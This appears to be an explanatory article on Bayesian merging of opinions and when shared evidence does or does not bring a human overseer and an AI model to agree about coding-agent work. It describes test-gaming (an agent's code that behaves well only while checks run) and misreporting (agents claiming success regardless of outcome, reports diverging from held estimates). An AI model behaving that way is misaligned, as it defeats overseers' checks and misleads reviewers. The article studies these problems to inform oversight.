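# When shared evidence does not bring human overseers and AI models to agree

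## Priors, evidence and the two parties who share it

A human overseer and an AI model can look at the same data and still disagree about what is true, because they may have started from different expectations or may read the data differently. Researchers usually study such cases with Bayesian probability theory, which represents beliefs as probabilities and gives a rule for revising them when evidence comes in. They can use that rule to work out when more shared evidence will end a disagreement and when no amount of it will. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers developed most of the theory with people, or idealised versions of them, in mind. It is relevant to AI because people now give models a lot of work that they don't have time to check.

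Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software largely on its own, has just finished a batch of work that nobody has reviewed. The human overseer, who must approve or reject the work, assigns a probability of 1/3 that it is sound. An AI model assisting with the review assigns 2/3. Both then read the same log of spot checks, which shows whether the work passed or failed each one.

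A gap of that size is realistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), AI models reviewed patches (proposed code changes) that coding agents had written for 100 software tasks. They could read the code but not see test results. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but 35% of the patches worked. An overseer who knew only the agent's track record would start with a prior near 1/3, while a model like GPT-5.2-Codex would start a little above 2/3.

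### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. So 1/3 is odds of 1 to 2, and 2/3 is odds of 2 to 1. Write $S$ for "the work is sound" and $e$ for a piece of evidence, such as one passed check. Bayes' rule then reads

$$\frac{P(S \mid e)}{P(\neg S \mid e)} \;=\; \frac{P(e \mid S)}{P(e \mid \neg S)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(\neg S)}$$

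The fraction on the far right is the prior odds. A party's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before seeing the evidence. The middle fraction compares two likelihoods. A likelihood is how probable the party thinks the evidence is if a given hypothesis is true. The left side is the posterior odds, and the posterior is the set of probabilities the party holds after taking the evidence into account. The evidence affects the comparison through the middle fraction and "in no other way", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* puts it.

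Philosophers disagree about what a prior is, though they use the same arithmetic. In the tradition of Keynes, Jeffreys and Jaynes, a prior should reflect a reasoned assessment of how plausible a hypothesis is. An overseer and a model with the same background information but different priors would therefore need to explain the difference. In the tradition of Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage, a prior is an individual's degree of belief, so the overseer's prior of 1/3 and the model's prior of 2/3 for the same hypothesis may both be acceptable.

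Now suppose that sound work passes a check with probability 0.8 and unsound work with probability 0.2. Each pass multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Each fail divides them by 4, so a fail cancels a pass and only the difference between the two counts matters. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, derives the general formula for this two-possibility case. With $p$ for the prior probability of soundness, $q$ for the chance that a check gives the right verdict (here 0.8) and $d$ for passes minus fails, the posterior is

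$$P(S \mid \text{log}) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{d}}$$

| Passes minus fails | Overseer | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 0.889 | 0.970 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.992 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.9995 | 0.0015 |

Once passes outnumber fails by five, the two posteriors are about 0.998 and 0.9995, and the priors make little difference. If the work is sound, this takes a little over eight checks on average. If it is unsound, fails come to outnumber passes and both posteriors fall towards zero, so the two parties end up agreeing on the correct answer.

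"Washed out" here means only that the difference in probability shrinks. The model's odds remain four times the overseer's from the start to the bottom row, so the model is always exactly one pass ahead. Whether the remaining difference matters depends on the decision. If a firm accepts unreviewed work only above a probability of 0.999, the model's probability is high enough at five net passes, while the overseer's needs one more.

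### What the calculation assumed

The arithmetic above is uncontroversial, but it rests on five assumptions, and each of them can fail.

The parties shared a list of two possibilities, "sound" and "unsound", and neither party gave either one probability zero. A probability of zero would have stayed at zero however long the log, because multiplying zero by 4 gives zero. The technical condition is absolute continuity, which means that whatever one party gives probability zero, the other also gives probability zero. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, from a series of online lectures in economics, describes the two-way version as agreement about which events are possible, with any amount of disagreement about how probable they are. The truth may still be missing from a list both parties agree on, which is called misspecification. For example, a patient may have a disorder that medicine has not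 yet identified. In the spot-check case, the agent might have written code that recognises the checks and behaves well only while they run. A party that never thought of this will take a clean log as near-proof of soundness.

They also shared likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, and both treated the checks as independent given whether the work is sound, which allows the factors of 4 to multiply. If all the checks have the same blind spot, ten passes may be worth little more than one. Liang remarks that it is unclear how anyone would have come to know such numbers, and they are hard to get for software. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that project maintainers would turn down roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests of a well-known benchmark. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late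 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback. That figure measures how often passing work was unacceptable, which depends on the quality of the agents as well as the tests, so it is not a likelihood. It does show that passing a whole test suite can be weak evidence. The formula also gives the same posterior for 5 passes and no fails as for 50 passes and 45 fails, although a pass rate near one half fits neither 0.8 nor 0.2. A sensible reader of the longer log would begin to doubt the checks themselves, and two parties who doubt the likelihoods can keep disagreeing indefinitely.

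The data must be able to settle the question. This property, called identification, holds when different answers would produce different long-run data. Suppose the checks test only whether the code runs, and the question is whether it does what the customer wanted. A pass may then be equally probable either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and both parties keep their priors however many passes they see. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which agents wrote code to operate a company's business software. Malformed code produced error messages at once, but a poor choice or a breach of company policy usually produced none. The agents almost always reported success, whether the result was optimal, mediocre or wrong, so an overseer who had only those reports would learn next to nothing from them.

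Both parties updated correctly. Each multiplied its odds by 4 and gave a fail the same weight as a pass. Neither people nor language models do this reliably.

Agreement also depends on both parties reporting honestly, but the overseer sees only the probability the model reports, not the one it holds. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) compared AI code reviewers given different instructions about how costly a mistake would be and what threshold to apply. For the same patch and the same evidence, the reported probability of failure changed with those instructions, even though the chance that a patch fails doesn't depend on what the failure would cost. A reader can't separate the estimate of risk in such a number from the caution the instructions introduced, even without any deceit.

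### What counts as a model's prior

An overseer's prior is the probability the overseer would have given before opening the log. For an AI model, writers use "prior" for at least three different things, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another.

One is the network's learning bias, the tendency of its architecture and training procedure to favour some patterns over others before any data arrive. Researchers can measure this bias directly in small networks. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) sampled a hundred million random settings of a network's parameters and recorded which function each setting computed. Each function took seven yes-or-no inputs and returned a yes or a no. There are $2^{128}$ such functions, but simple ones came up far more often than complex ones, and the probability of getting a function of complexity $K$ fell roughly as $2^{-K}$.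 The effect depended on the set-up, and spreading the random parameters widely enough tipped the bias towards complex functions.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) stresses that what matters is how probability spreads over the functions a network can compute. A preference for simple functions helps only if simple functions are the right ones for the task. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical discussion of the same line of work, argues that every learning method must make restrictive assumptions and that a Bayesian analysis locates those assumptions in the prior. Two learners with different biases can therefore fit the same training data and disagree on new cases.

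Training also leaves a prior in a model's weights. This trained prior consists of the answers the model leans towards before it sees anything relevant. The coding agents that equated running code with success are an example. Their training had rewarded them densely for code that executes, and *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* describes the result as a "learned prior" that doesn't transfer to business tasks. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the trained prior as the distribution of a model's answers before any outside information, and compares it with the distribution after a source has proposed a particular answer. It splits the change into a pull towards the proposed answer and a reweighting of the model's earlier leanings. A rational update has only the pull, because evidence carries the same weight whatever the prior, just as a pass is worth a factor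 of 4 to both the overseer and the model.

Finally, an overseer can ask a model to state a probability before the evidence appears in its context (the text it is given). The 2/3 in the spot-check example is a stated prior. These numbers are easy to collect but can mislead. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities of related events and checked whether the answers followed basic rules, such as that the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes sum to 1. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for a smaller model, Gemma 4. So an overseer who asks for a prior in one chat and a posterior in another may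 be comparing numbers that don't come from a single set of beliefs.

Extreme estimates cause a different problem. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that if a model already reports 100%, supporting evidence can't raise the figure, so an experimenter can't tell whether the evidence had any effect. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, for example, Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99% before the agent had written any code.

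Proposals to give a model the human's prior mostly concern the learning bias, because they deal with how a model generalises from its training data. Experiments that give a model a document contradicting the answer it already tends to give concern the trained prior. Experiments in which researchers ask a model for a number, show it evidence and ask again concern the stated prior. Direct comparisons with Bayes' rule usually work this way.

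### Why a lasting gap matters for oversight

Two colleagues can leave a disagreement about a batch of code unresolved without much harm. Disagreement matters more in supervision because one party's verdict takes effect on the other. A mistaken overseer discards good work and corrects the model towards the same mistake, while a mistaken model misleads the person relying on its reports. The overseer often can't tell which of them is wrong, or whether they disagree because they have different priors, because they read the log differently, or because the model's report doesn't match its estimate.

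Accepting work the model rates highly and sending only the rest to a person saves the overseer's time, but Kaddour and colleagues warn that this becomes dangerous when stated probabilities don't match actual success rates. Across their models and methods, 62% of the estimates for patches that failed were 0.7 or higher, so a cut-off at 0.7 would have accepted most of the failures. Agreement between models doesn't guarantee accuracy either. When the study's three models predicted success or failure before the agent began, they all agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

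Value learning and scalable oversight both depend on how such gaps behave. In value learning, an AI system infers what people want from their choices, corrections or ratings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a wrong objective function as one source of accidents, and value learning responds to that problem. But a system that starts out nearly certain of a mistaken account of what people want may treat their corrections as noise. Scalable oversight covers methods that let people supervise AI work they could not fully check unaided. The concern there is that the human judge may be the one who starts out wrong.

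Four positions on the gap recur in the literature. Two are predictions and two are proposals, so a person can hold more than one.

- Enough shared evidence brings the overseer and the model together, as Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 for parties who agree on what is possible.
- Rational parties can stay apart forever, because they rule out different things or because they read the same evidence through different likelihoods.
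- The parties should exchange opinions as well as data, since an opinion carries information about whatever lies behind it.
- Developers should give the model the human's prior, so that it draws from a body of data the conclusions the human would have drawn.

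## The case that enough shared evidence brings beliefs together

In the spot-check example, the overseer and the model start a third apart and almost agree after five net passes. On the view this section covers, that outcome is normal, even in problems that go well beyond two hypotheses and a known error rate. Rational agents who acquire the same evidence will, on this view, resolve their disagreements. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of persuasion in online discussion, calls this the "optimistic thesis" about learning, a name it takes from the philosophers Nielsen and Stewart. The thesis's main support is a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which Parmigiani (2012) summarized in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data."

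### Why subjective Bayesians needed it

Subjective Bayesians, in the tradition of Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage, ask only that a person's probabilities be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* sets out an objection to this view. If scientific conclusions depend on priors, and nothing settles which prior to use, it is hard to see why the conclusions should count as objective. Objective Bayesians such as Jaynes can answer by restricting which priors are permissible. Subjective Bayesians reject such restrictions, so they argued that the choice of prior stops mattering once there is enough evidence.

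Edwards, Lindman and Savage argued in 1963 that even if your opinion differs radically from your neighbour's at first, applying Bayes' theorem to enough shared evidence will ordinarily make the two "nearly indistinguishable". They took this to be one reason people call empirical research objective. Suppes put more of the burden on the experimenter in 1966. In his account, a well-designed experiment swamps the differences between priors. By that standard, a log of checks is a poor experiment if the overseer and the model still disagree widely after seeing it.

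The results became more general over time. Savage's 1954 book, *The Foundations of Statistics*, dealt with cases much like the spot checks, with a finite list of hypotheses and repeated independent observations. Blackwell and Dubins dropped both restrictions. Gaifman and Snir (1982) proved related results for hypotheses stated as sentences in a formal language, including sentences about infinitely many cases, such as "every check will pass".

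### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

The theorem needs a measure of how far apart two parties are. Write $H$ for the overseer's probabilities and $M$ for the model's. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap in the probabilities they give to any single event:

$$d(H, M) = \sup_{A} \, |H(A) - M(A)|$$

This distance runs from 0, when the two agree on everything, to 1, when there is some event that one party is certain will happen and the other is certain won't. It is a strict standard, because two parties at a distance of 0.01 give probabilities within one percentage point on every question about the data, including questions about the infinite future, such as whether the pass rate will settle at 0.8.

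Let $H_n$ and $M_n$ be the two parties' probabilities after both have seen the first $n$ observations and updated on them by Bayes' rule. Suppose that $H$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $M$, so that whatever the model gives probability zero, the overseer gives probability zero too. Then

$$d(H_n, M_n) \to 0 \quad \text{with } H\text{-probability } 1$$

The theorem's condition is that the model leaves open everything the overseer leaves open. The overseer is then certain that their beliefs will merge. The model need not be certain, because it may leave open some streams of data that the overseer has ruled out, and the theorem doesn't cover those. If each party leaves open whatever the other does, both are certain of merging. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, add that the condition is necessary as well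 as sufficient, a result they credit to Kalai and Lehrer, so parties who rule out different things can't expect this kind of agreement.

The theorem doesn't require the observations to be independent or the error rates to stay fixed. The parties can disagree about how reliable the checks are, as long as the condition holds. But only their forecasts of future checks merge, so they can still disagree about something the checks never reveal.

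### Why the forecasts come together

The proof follows a single number. After $n$ checks, take the probability the overseer had given to exactly this log and divide it by the probability the model had given to it:

$$Z_n = \frac{H(x_1, \ldots, x_n)}{M(x_1, \ldots, x_n)}$$

The ratio starts at 1. In the spot-check example it falls to 0.667 if the first check passes, because the model thought a pass more likely than the overseer did, and rises to 1.5 if the check fails. The model gives a first pass probability 0.6. So by the model's reckoning the expected value of the ratio after one check is $0.6 \times 0.667 + 0.4 \times 1.5 = 1$, which is where it began. The same cancellation happens at every step and for any pair of priors, because multiplying by the model's probability of an outcome removes the denominator:

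$$\sum_{x} M(x \mid x_{1:n}) \, \frac{H(x_{1:n}, x)}{M(x_{1:n}, x)} = \frac{\sum_x H(x_{1:n}, x)}{M(x_{1:n})} = Z_n$$

A quantity like this, whose expected next value always equals its present value, is called a martingale. Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that can't go below zero converges to a finite limit with probability 1. Here the limit is 1/2 if the work is sound and 2 if it is unsound.

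Each new observation multiplies $Z_n$ by the overseer's probability for that observation divided by the model's. If the running product stops moving, those factors must be getting close to 1, which means that the two parties are giving nearly the same probability to each thing that happens. Extending this to the whole future takes a little more work. The proof in QuantEcon's lecture writes the distance as

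$$d(H_n, M_n) = \frac{E_M\big[\,|Z_\infty - Z_n| \;\big|\; x_{1:n}\big]}{2 Z_n}$$

where $Z_\infty$ is the limit. The numerator is the amount of movement the model still expects in the ratio, and it shrinks to zero as the ratio settles. The denominator settles at a positive number, except on streams to which the overseer gives probability zero. Absolute continuity keeps the ratio from growing without limit along streams the overseer expects. At the start of the spot-check example the formula gives $(\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1)/2 = \tfrac{1}{3}$, the original gap between the two priors.

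The distance between two parties' beliefs doesn't have to fall with every observation. QuantEcon gives an example with five possible outcomes in which two parties start 0.2 apart. After one observation, the expected distance is 0.233 as one party calculates it and 0.3 as the other does, and the next observation brings it to zero. So an overseer and a model whose beliefs move apart after a new batch of evidence may still come to agree as they see more.

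### The next observation, the whole future and the truth

Agreement in total variation over the whole future is often more than anyone needs. An overseer may care only whether the model's forecast for the next check is close to their own. Kalai and Lehrer, whose interest came from game theory, called agreement about the next observation weak merging, and agreement about the entire future, as in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, strong merging. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) describes how they used merging to show that rational players in an endlessly repeated game come to play an approximate equilibrium, provided that their beliefs don't rule out how the game will actually go.

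Weak merging can happen much sooner. In a simulation by QuantEcon, a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist who expects 89% watch the same 600 flips of a coin whose true rate is 65%. By the end, their forecasts for the next flip are about one percentage point apart. The total variation distance between their forecasts for the whole future has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23, because they still disagree noticeably about the long-run frequency. After $n$ flips, the next-flip gap shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and the whole-future distance roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so reducing that distance to 0.05 would take almost 14,000 flips. The two measures differ less in the spot-check example, where the parties start 0.2 apart on the next check and 0.333 apart on the whole future.

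Merging with another person also differs from converging to the truth, which has its own theorem and involves only one party. According to Stewart and Nielsen, if the observations eventually determine whether an event is true, the party's probability for it goes to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, with probability 1 by the party's own prior. Stewart and Ojea Quintana (2017) note in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning* that conditioning can bring two people's probabilities close together even when they don't go to 0 or 1. For example, two people who watch a fair coin for long enough will agree that the next flip has a probability of about one half of landing heads, though neither will ever be certain how it will land.

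The Blackwell–Dubins theorem connects a party to the truth if the other "party" is the actual chance process. A forecaster who gives probability zero only to things that really have probability zero will, with real probability 1, merge with the real chances. This works for the overseer and the model in the spot-check example, because the correct description is one of the two on their list and both gave it positive weight. It fails for the coin watchers, because they spread their priors over every rate between 0 and 1, so neither gives any weight to a rate of exactly 65%. QuantEcon shows that each one's distance from the true process over the whole future stays at 1 forever, although their forecasts for the next flip converge on 65% and they merge with each other. Proving that they merge with each other on that particular coin requires a different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

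### A limit on the total disagreement

"Eventually" is not much use to someone who has to approve a batch of code this week. A bound that goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction is more concrete. Suppose the overseer gives probability $w$ to the model's whole way of forecasting being the right one, and spreads the remaining $1 - w$ over alternatives. The overseer's probability for any log is then at least $w$ times the model's:

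$$H(x_{1:n}) \ge w \, M(x_{1:n}), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln \frac{M(x_{1:n})}{H(x_{1:n})} \le \ln \frac{1}{w}$$

This holds for every log of every length. The logarithm on the left splits into a sum with one term per observation. The expected value of each term, by the model's reckoning, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two parties' forecasts for that observation, which is the average log of the ratio between the model's probability and the overseer's. Adding up the terms gives the bound that Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, take as their starting point:

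$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} E_M\big[\mathrm{KL}(M_t \,\|\, H_t)\big] \le \ln \frac{1}{w}$$

Here $M_t$ and $H_t$ are the forecasts for observation $t$ alone. If the model is right and an overseer gives its method one chance in a million, the expected gap adds up to at most $\ln(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 13.8$, even over an infinite log.

Pinsker's inequality, which Huttegger and colleagues use to relate different measures of distance, converts the total of 13.8 into a number of checks. It implies that each observation on which the two forecasts are at least 0.1 apart uses up at least 0.02 of the total. On average, then, the overseer and the model can be at least 0.1 apart on at most about 690 checks, and at least 0.3 apart on at most about 77. These limits are encouraging, given that the overseer began by all but dismissing the model. In the spot-check example, the overseer's prior equals an even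 mixture of the model's prior and certainty that the work is unsound, so $w$ is 1/2 and the limit on the total is much smaller, at $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The exact total is 0.23.

The bound doesn't determine when the disagreements will happen. A model might forecast a pass rate of 0.8 for the first thousand checks and 0.2 after that, because it has noticed that the software relies on a certificate that will expire. The overseer forecasts 0.8 throughout, apart from giving a one-in-a-million weight to the model's method. For a thousand checks their forecasts are the same, so no result in the log can change either one's beliefs. Their beliefs would appear to have merged, although their total variation distance over the whole future would still be close to 1. If the model is right, nearly all of the disagreement measured by the 13.8 occurs after check 1,000. Each fail then multiplies the odds in the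 model's favour by 4, so ten more fails than passes are enough to overcome odds of a million to one, which takes about 17 checks.

When the list of hypotheses is simple, as with repeated independent draws, forecasting error typically falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a party can estimate how accurate its forecasts will be after a given number of observations. Chernov and colleagues point out that no useful estimate of this kind is available for Solomonoff's universal predictor, which gives some weight to every process a computer could simulate. They instead use the data so far to bound the errors still to come, and this bound can be far smaller than the original bound on total errors. In one example, a predictor sees the same complicated picture over and over. The original bound allows for about six million errors, because the picture takes about six million bits to describe. Once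 the predictor has seen the picture, the bound on future errors drops to a small constant. The 13.8 is also only an average, so the total for a particular log can be higher. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, prove bounds that hold with high probability.

A more serious difficulty arises when one of the parties is a trained network. In theory, a model trained to predict sequences from many sources will forecast like a Bayesian who mixes those sources, if training finds the best possible predictor. Real training falls a little short. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, measure the shortfall as $\eta$, the extra prediction loss over the whole training mixture, and show that it can add an error of order $\eta/w$ in a source with weight $w$. For a source with a weight of one in a million, a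 shortfall of a thousandth of a bit can add an error of order 1,000, while the ideal predictor's bound is about 20 bits. In their proof, the model makes its mistakes right after a stretch of data that the rare source always produces but that hardly ever occurs in training, so the mistakes add almost nothing to the training loss. Averaged over sources in their training proportions, the extra error is only of order $\eta$. The ideal predictor's bound is therefore fairly safe to apply to a model on familiar kinds of work, but it may be far too optimistic on rare kinds.

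### Uncertain evidence and computable agents

Bayes' rule in its standard form treats evidence as certain, but an overseer may be unsure whether a flaky check really passed. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. Each party first settles on a new probability that the check passed, then averages its probabilities of soundness given a pass and given a failure, weighted by how likely it now thinks each result is. If the overseer and the model are both 90% sure that the first check passed, the overseer's probability of soundness becomes $0.9 \times 0.667 + 0.1 \times 0.111 = 0.611$ and the model's becomes 0.833.

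Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, proved that merging carries over to evidence of this sort when it is "uncertain but solid", meaning that both parties end up with the same new probabilities for the evidence, as in the example. Stewart and Nielsen list the further conditions. The most substantive is that a party's future probabilities must on average equal its present ones, so it can't foresee being talked into something. They also extend the result from pairs to groups, such as a review team whose members' priors are all mixtures of a few starting points and agree on what is possible. When the evidence is fluid, so that the new probability depends partly on what each party believed beforehand, merging fails in general. Huttegger concludes that we can expect sustained rational disagreement in many such situations. This restricts the optimistic thesis,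 since much of what an overseer relies on, such as an impression that some code looks careless, is probably closer to fluid evidence than to a pass or a fail.

Absolute continuity can seem an arbitrary requirement, because it concerns events that no finite log could settle. Zaffora Blando explains it in terms of randomness, for agents whose priors a computer could calculate. A stream is random relative to a prior if it has all the statistical regularities that the prior leads one to expect and that an algorithm could test for. If a party expects a pass rate of 0.8, for example, a stream that settles at 0.5 isn't random by that party's standard. If every stream that is random by the overseer's prior is also random by the model's, the model's forecasts will merge with the overseer's, with probability 1 by the overseer's prior. This holds for several standard definitions of randomness, though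 not for the weakest. The result makes absolute continuity easier to interpret, because it shows that the two parties need to expect the same broad regularities in the data, even if they disagree about the details. It doesn't extend the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to new cases, since agreement about randomness is a stronger condition than absolute continuity.

### Who judges "with probability 1"

The best-known objection is that the theorem guarantees merging only "with probability 1", or "almost surely". If passes and fails alternate forever in the log, the overseer and the model are 0.222 apart after each pass and 0.333 apart again after each fail, so they never merge. This does not contradict the theorem, because both parties gave this log probability zero. Each was certain that the pass rate would settle at either 0.8 or 0.2, but that certainty came from their priors, and the actual pass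 rate may settle at neither.

Clark Glymour argued in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) that the theorems establish only that a Bayesian is certain of reaching the truth, not that the Bayesian will reach it. John Earman made a similar complaint in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). Gordon Belot developed the objection in 2013 using a topological notion of size instead of a probabilistic one. By that standard, the data streams on which a Bayesian fails to converge can be the typical ones, yet the Bayesian must give failure a probability of zero. Belot considered this a kind of arrogance. The exceptional cases can matter in ordinary statistics too. QuantEcon cites work by Diaconis and Freedman on models with infinitely many parameters, in which a posterior can fail to converge to the true value even though the prior didn't exclude it.

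One reply accepts the point about certainty and treats the theorems as results about consistency. If an overseer and a model agree on what is possible, neither can coherently expect their disagreement to last, which is useful to know when deciding whether to run more checks. This is less reassuring to an outside auditor, who may think a pass rate of one half is quite likely and so has no reason to trust the two parties' shared confidence. Jessi Cisewski and colleagues answered Belot in 2018, arguing that the topological standard would itself force people into extreme prior opinions, for instance about how observed frequencies behave in the long run. Adam Elga (2016) replied that a Bayesian can be as humble as Belot wants by giving up countable additivity, the rule that lets probabilities be summed over infinitely many exclusive cases. But the merging theorems assume that rule, so a Bayesian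 who gives it up can no longer rely on them.

Huttegger and colleagues identify individual streams on which merging happens. They consider an overseer with a computable prior and all the computable models close enough to that prior for the total expected KL divergence to be finite. This condition holds whenever the model gives the overseer's forecasts some positive weight. The summed gap between the model's next-observation forecasts and the overseer's is finite for every such model exactly when the stream is random by the overseer's prior, in a standard sense due to Per Martin-Löf. This replaces "almost every stream" with a definite set, but the set still depends on the overseer's prior, and nobody can tell from a finite log whether the stream that produced it belongs to the set.

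## The case that parties who rule out different things stay apart

Under the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, parties will come to agree if they already agree about what is possible. Critics of the optimistic thesis answer that this condition requires a great deal of prior agreement, and that an overseer and a model could both be rational without meeting it.

### A disagreement that no log can settle

Suppose the overseer, after years with the same coding agent, is certain that its work passes each check with probability exactly 0.8. The model has no such history and gives equal weight to every pass rate from 0 to 1. After $n$ checks and $s$ passes, the model's forecast for the next check is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. If 80 of the first 100 checks pass, the forecast is 0.794, and if 800 of the first 1,000 pass, it is 0.799. The overseer's forecast stays at 0.8, so the two soon agree about the next check.

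The overseer and the model never agree about the long-run rate. The overseer gives probability 1 to a rate of exactly 0.8, while the model gives it probability 0, since an even spread puts no weight on any single rate. The total variation distance between them is therefore 1 at the start and stays 1 after every log. The proof of the theorem required the ratio of the two parties' probabilities for the log to converge. Here the ratio of the overseer's probability to the model's is about 10 after 80 passes in 100 checks and about 100 after 8,000 passes in 10,000, and it keeps growing roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of checks.

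The disagreement over whether the pass rate is exactly 0.8 also affects questions about finite logs. After 80 passes in 100, the overseer is practically certain that the pass rate over the next 100,000 checks will fall within one percentage point of 0.8, while the model gives this a probability of about 20%. After 8,000 passes in 10,000, the model's figure has risen to about 98%. But the two are then just as far apart as before on whether the rate over the next ten million checks will fall within a tenth of a percentage point of 0.8. More data eventually settles each such question, but there is always a finer one on which they still disagree.

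Even the agreement about the next check depends on the overseer being right about the rate. If the real rate is 0.6, the model's forecast approaches 0.6 while the overseer's stays at 0.8. Under the model's probabilities before the log begins, the expected eventual gap between their forecasts is 0.34.

A rate of 0.8 has probability zero under the model but is still possible. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, give the example of an infinitely fine dart thrown at a line. Every point has probability zero, but the dart will still hit one. So two parties can "rule out different things" in the theorem's sense without either being dogmatic in the ordinary sense.

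### Merge or polarize

Nielsen and Stewart ask what happens when absolute continuity fails only slightly. They keep the requirement for finite evidence, so that any finite log the overseer thinks possible, the model thinks possible too. They drop it for events that no finite log could settle, such as the long-run rate being exactly 0.8. The overseer's prior $H$ then splits into two parts:

$$H = \delta H^{a} + (1-\delta) H^{s}$$

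$H^a$ is absolutely continuous with respect to the model's prior. $H^s$ is singular to it, which means that $H^s$ is certain of something to which the model gives probability zero. The weight $\delta$ measures how far the overseer's prior meets the Blackwell–Dubins condition. If the evidence eventually settles every question at issue, their Consensus-or-Polarization Law gives the overseer's own probabilities for how the disagreement will end:

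$$H(\text{distance} \to 0) = \delta, \qquad H(\text{distance} \to 1) = 1-\delta$$

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem is the case $\delta = 1$. Under the law, the overseer also can't coherently expect anything in between, such as a distance that settles at 0.6 or swings back and forth forever. The law also implies the converse that the previous section credited to Kalai and Lehrer.

A less stubborn overseer might give 30% probability to a rate of exactly 0.8 and spread the other 70% evenly over all rates. The model still spreads all of its probability evenly. Harold Jeffreys recommended priors of roughly the overseer's shape for testing a precise hypothesis. Here $\delta$ is 0.7, and the distance starts at 0.3. If 80 of the first 100 checks pass, the overseer's probability for exactly 0.8 rises to 0.81, and after 8,000 passes in 10,000 it is 0.98. The model's is still zero, so the distance has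 grown to 0.98. If the real rate is 0.65, the overseer's probability for exactly 0.8 falls toward zero and the two merge. The model is certain from the beginning that they will merge, because the overseer rules out nothing that the model considers possible.

"Polarization" in this law is less alarming than it sounds. In the example, the distance between the parties goes to 1, but their forecasts for the next check both go to 0.8, so an overseer who cares only about the next batch of code would never notice the polarization.

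### Does rationality require agreement about what is possible?

*The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) gives a new proof of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, based on bets and meant to make the theorem look less impressive. Suppose the overseer is certain of a pass rate of 0.8 and the model of 0.6. They agree that the model will pay the overseer \$3 for each pass and the overseer will pay the model \$7 for each fail. The overseer expects to gain $0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 7 = 1$ dollar per check, and the model expects to gain $0.4 \times 7 - 0.6 \times 3 = 1$ dollar per check. Each is certain that it will average a dollar per check over a long enough log, but they can't both be right because one side's gain is the other's loss.

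Miller and Sanchirico show how to set up such bets whenever two parties keep disagreeing by at least some fixed amount. Lasting disagreement therefore always includes disagreement about what is possible, and they think assuming absolute continuity is nearly the same as assuming convergence. Such an equivalence is useful if the condition is easier to check than its consequence, but absolute continuity is hard to check because it requires the parties to agree about every long-run statistic that anyone could define, including average winnings in bets nobody has thought of.

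Some philosophers defend the condition as a form of open-mindedness, on which a rational person gives every possibility some positive probability. That works for a finite list, but infinitely long logs allow so many possibilities that every prior must give some of them zero. Miller and Sanchirico give the example of someone who treats each check as an independent toss of a fair coin. This person spreads belief evenly over all logs of any fixed length, yet is certain that the long-run pass rate is one half. Nielsen and Stewart add that absolute continuity relates one prior to another, so a norm requiring it would have to specify which other prior. In large enough spaces, no prior can serve as the standard for all the rest.

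Cisewski and colleagues offer a different defence in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, based on the purpose of inquiry. Following the philosopher Charles Peirce, they require a sound method to give investigators the means to resolve disagreements through shared evidence. By that standard, priors that block resolution are defective. Nielsen and Stewart object that this requirement goes beyond coherence and updating, and they see no independent argument for it. They are right that coherence alone doesn't supply one, but an overseer setting up a review has a practical reason to avoid priors that no log could correct, whether or not rationality demands it.

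### Typical pairs of priors

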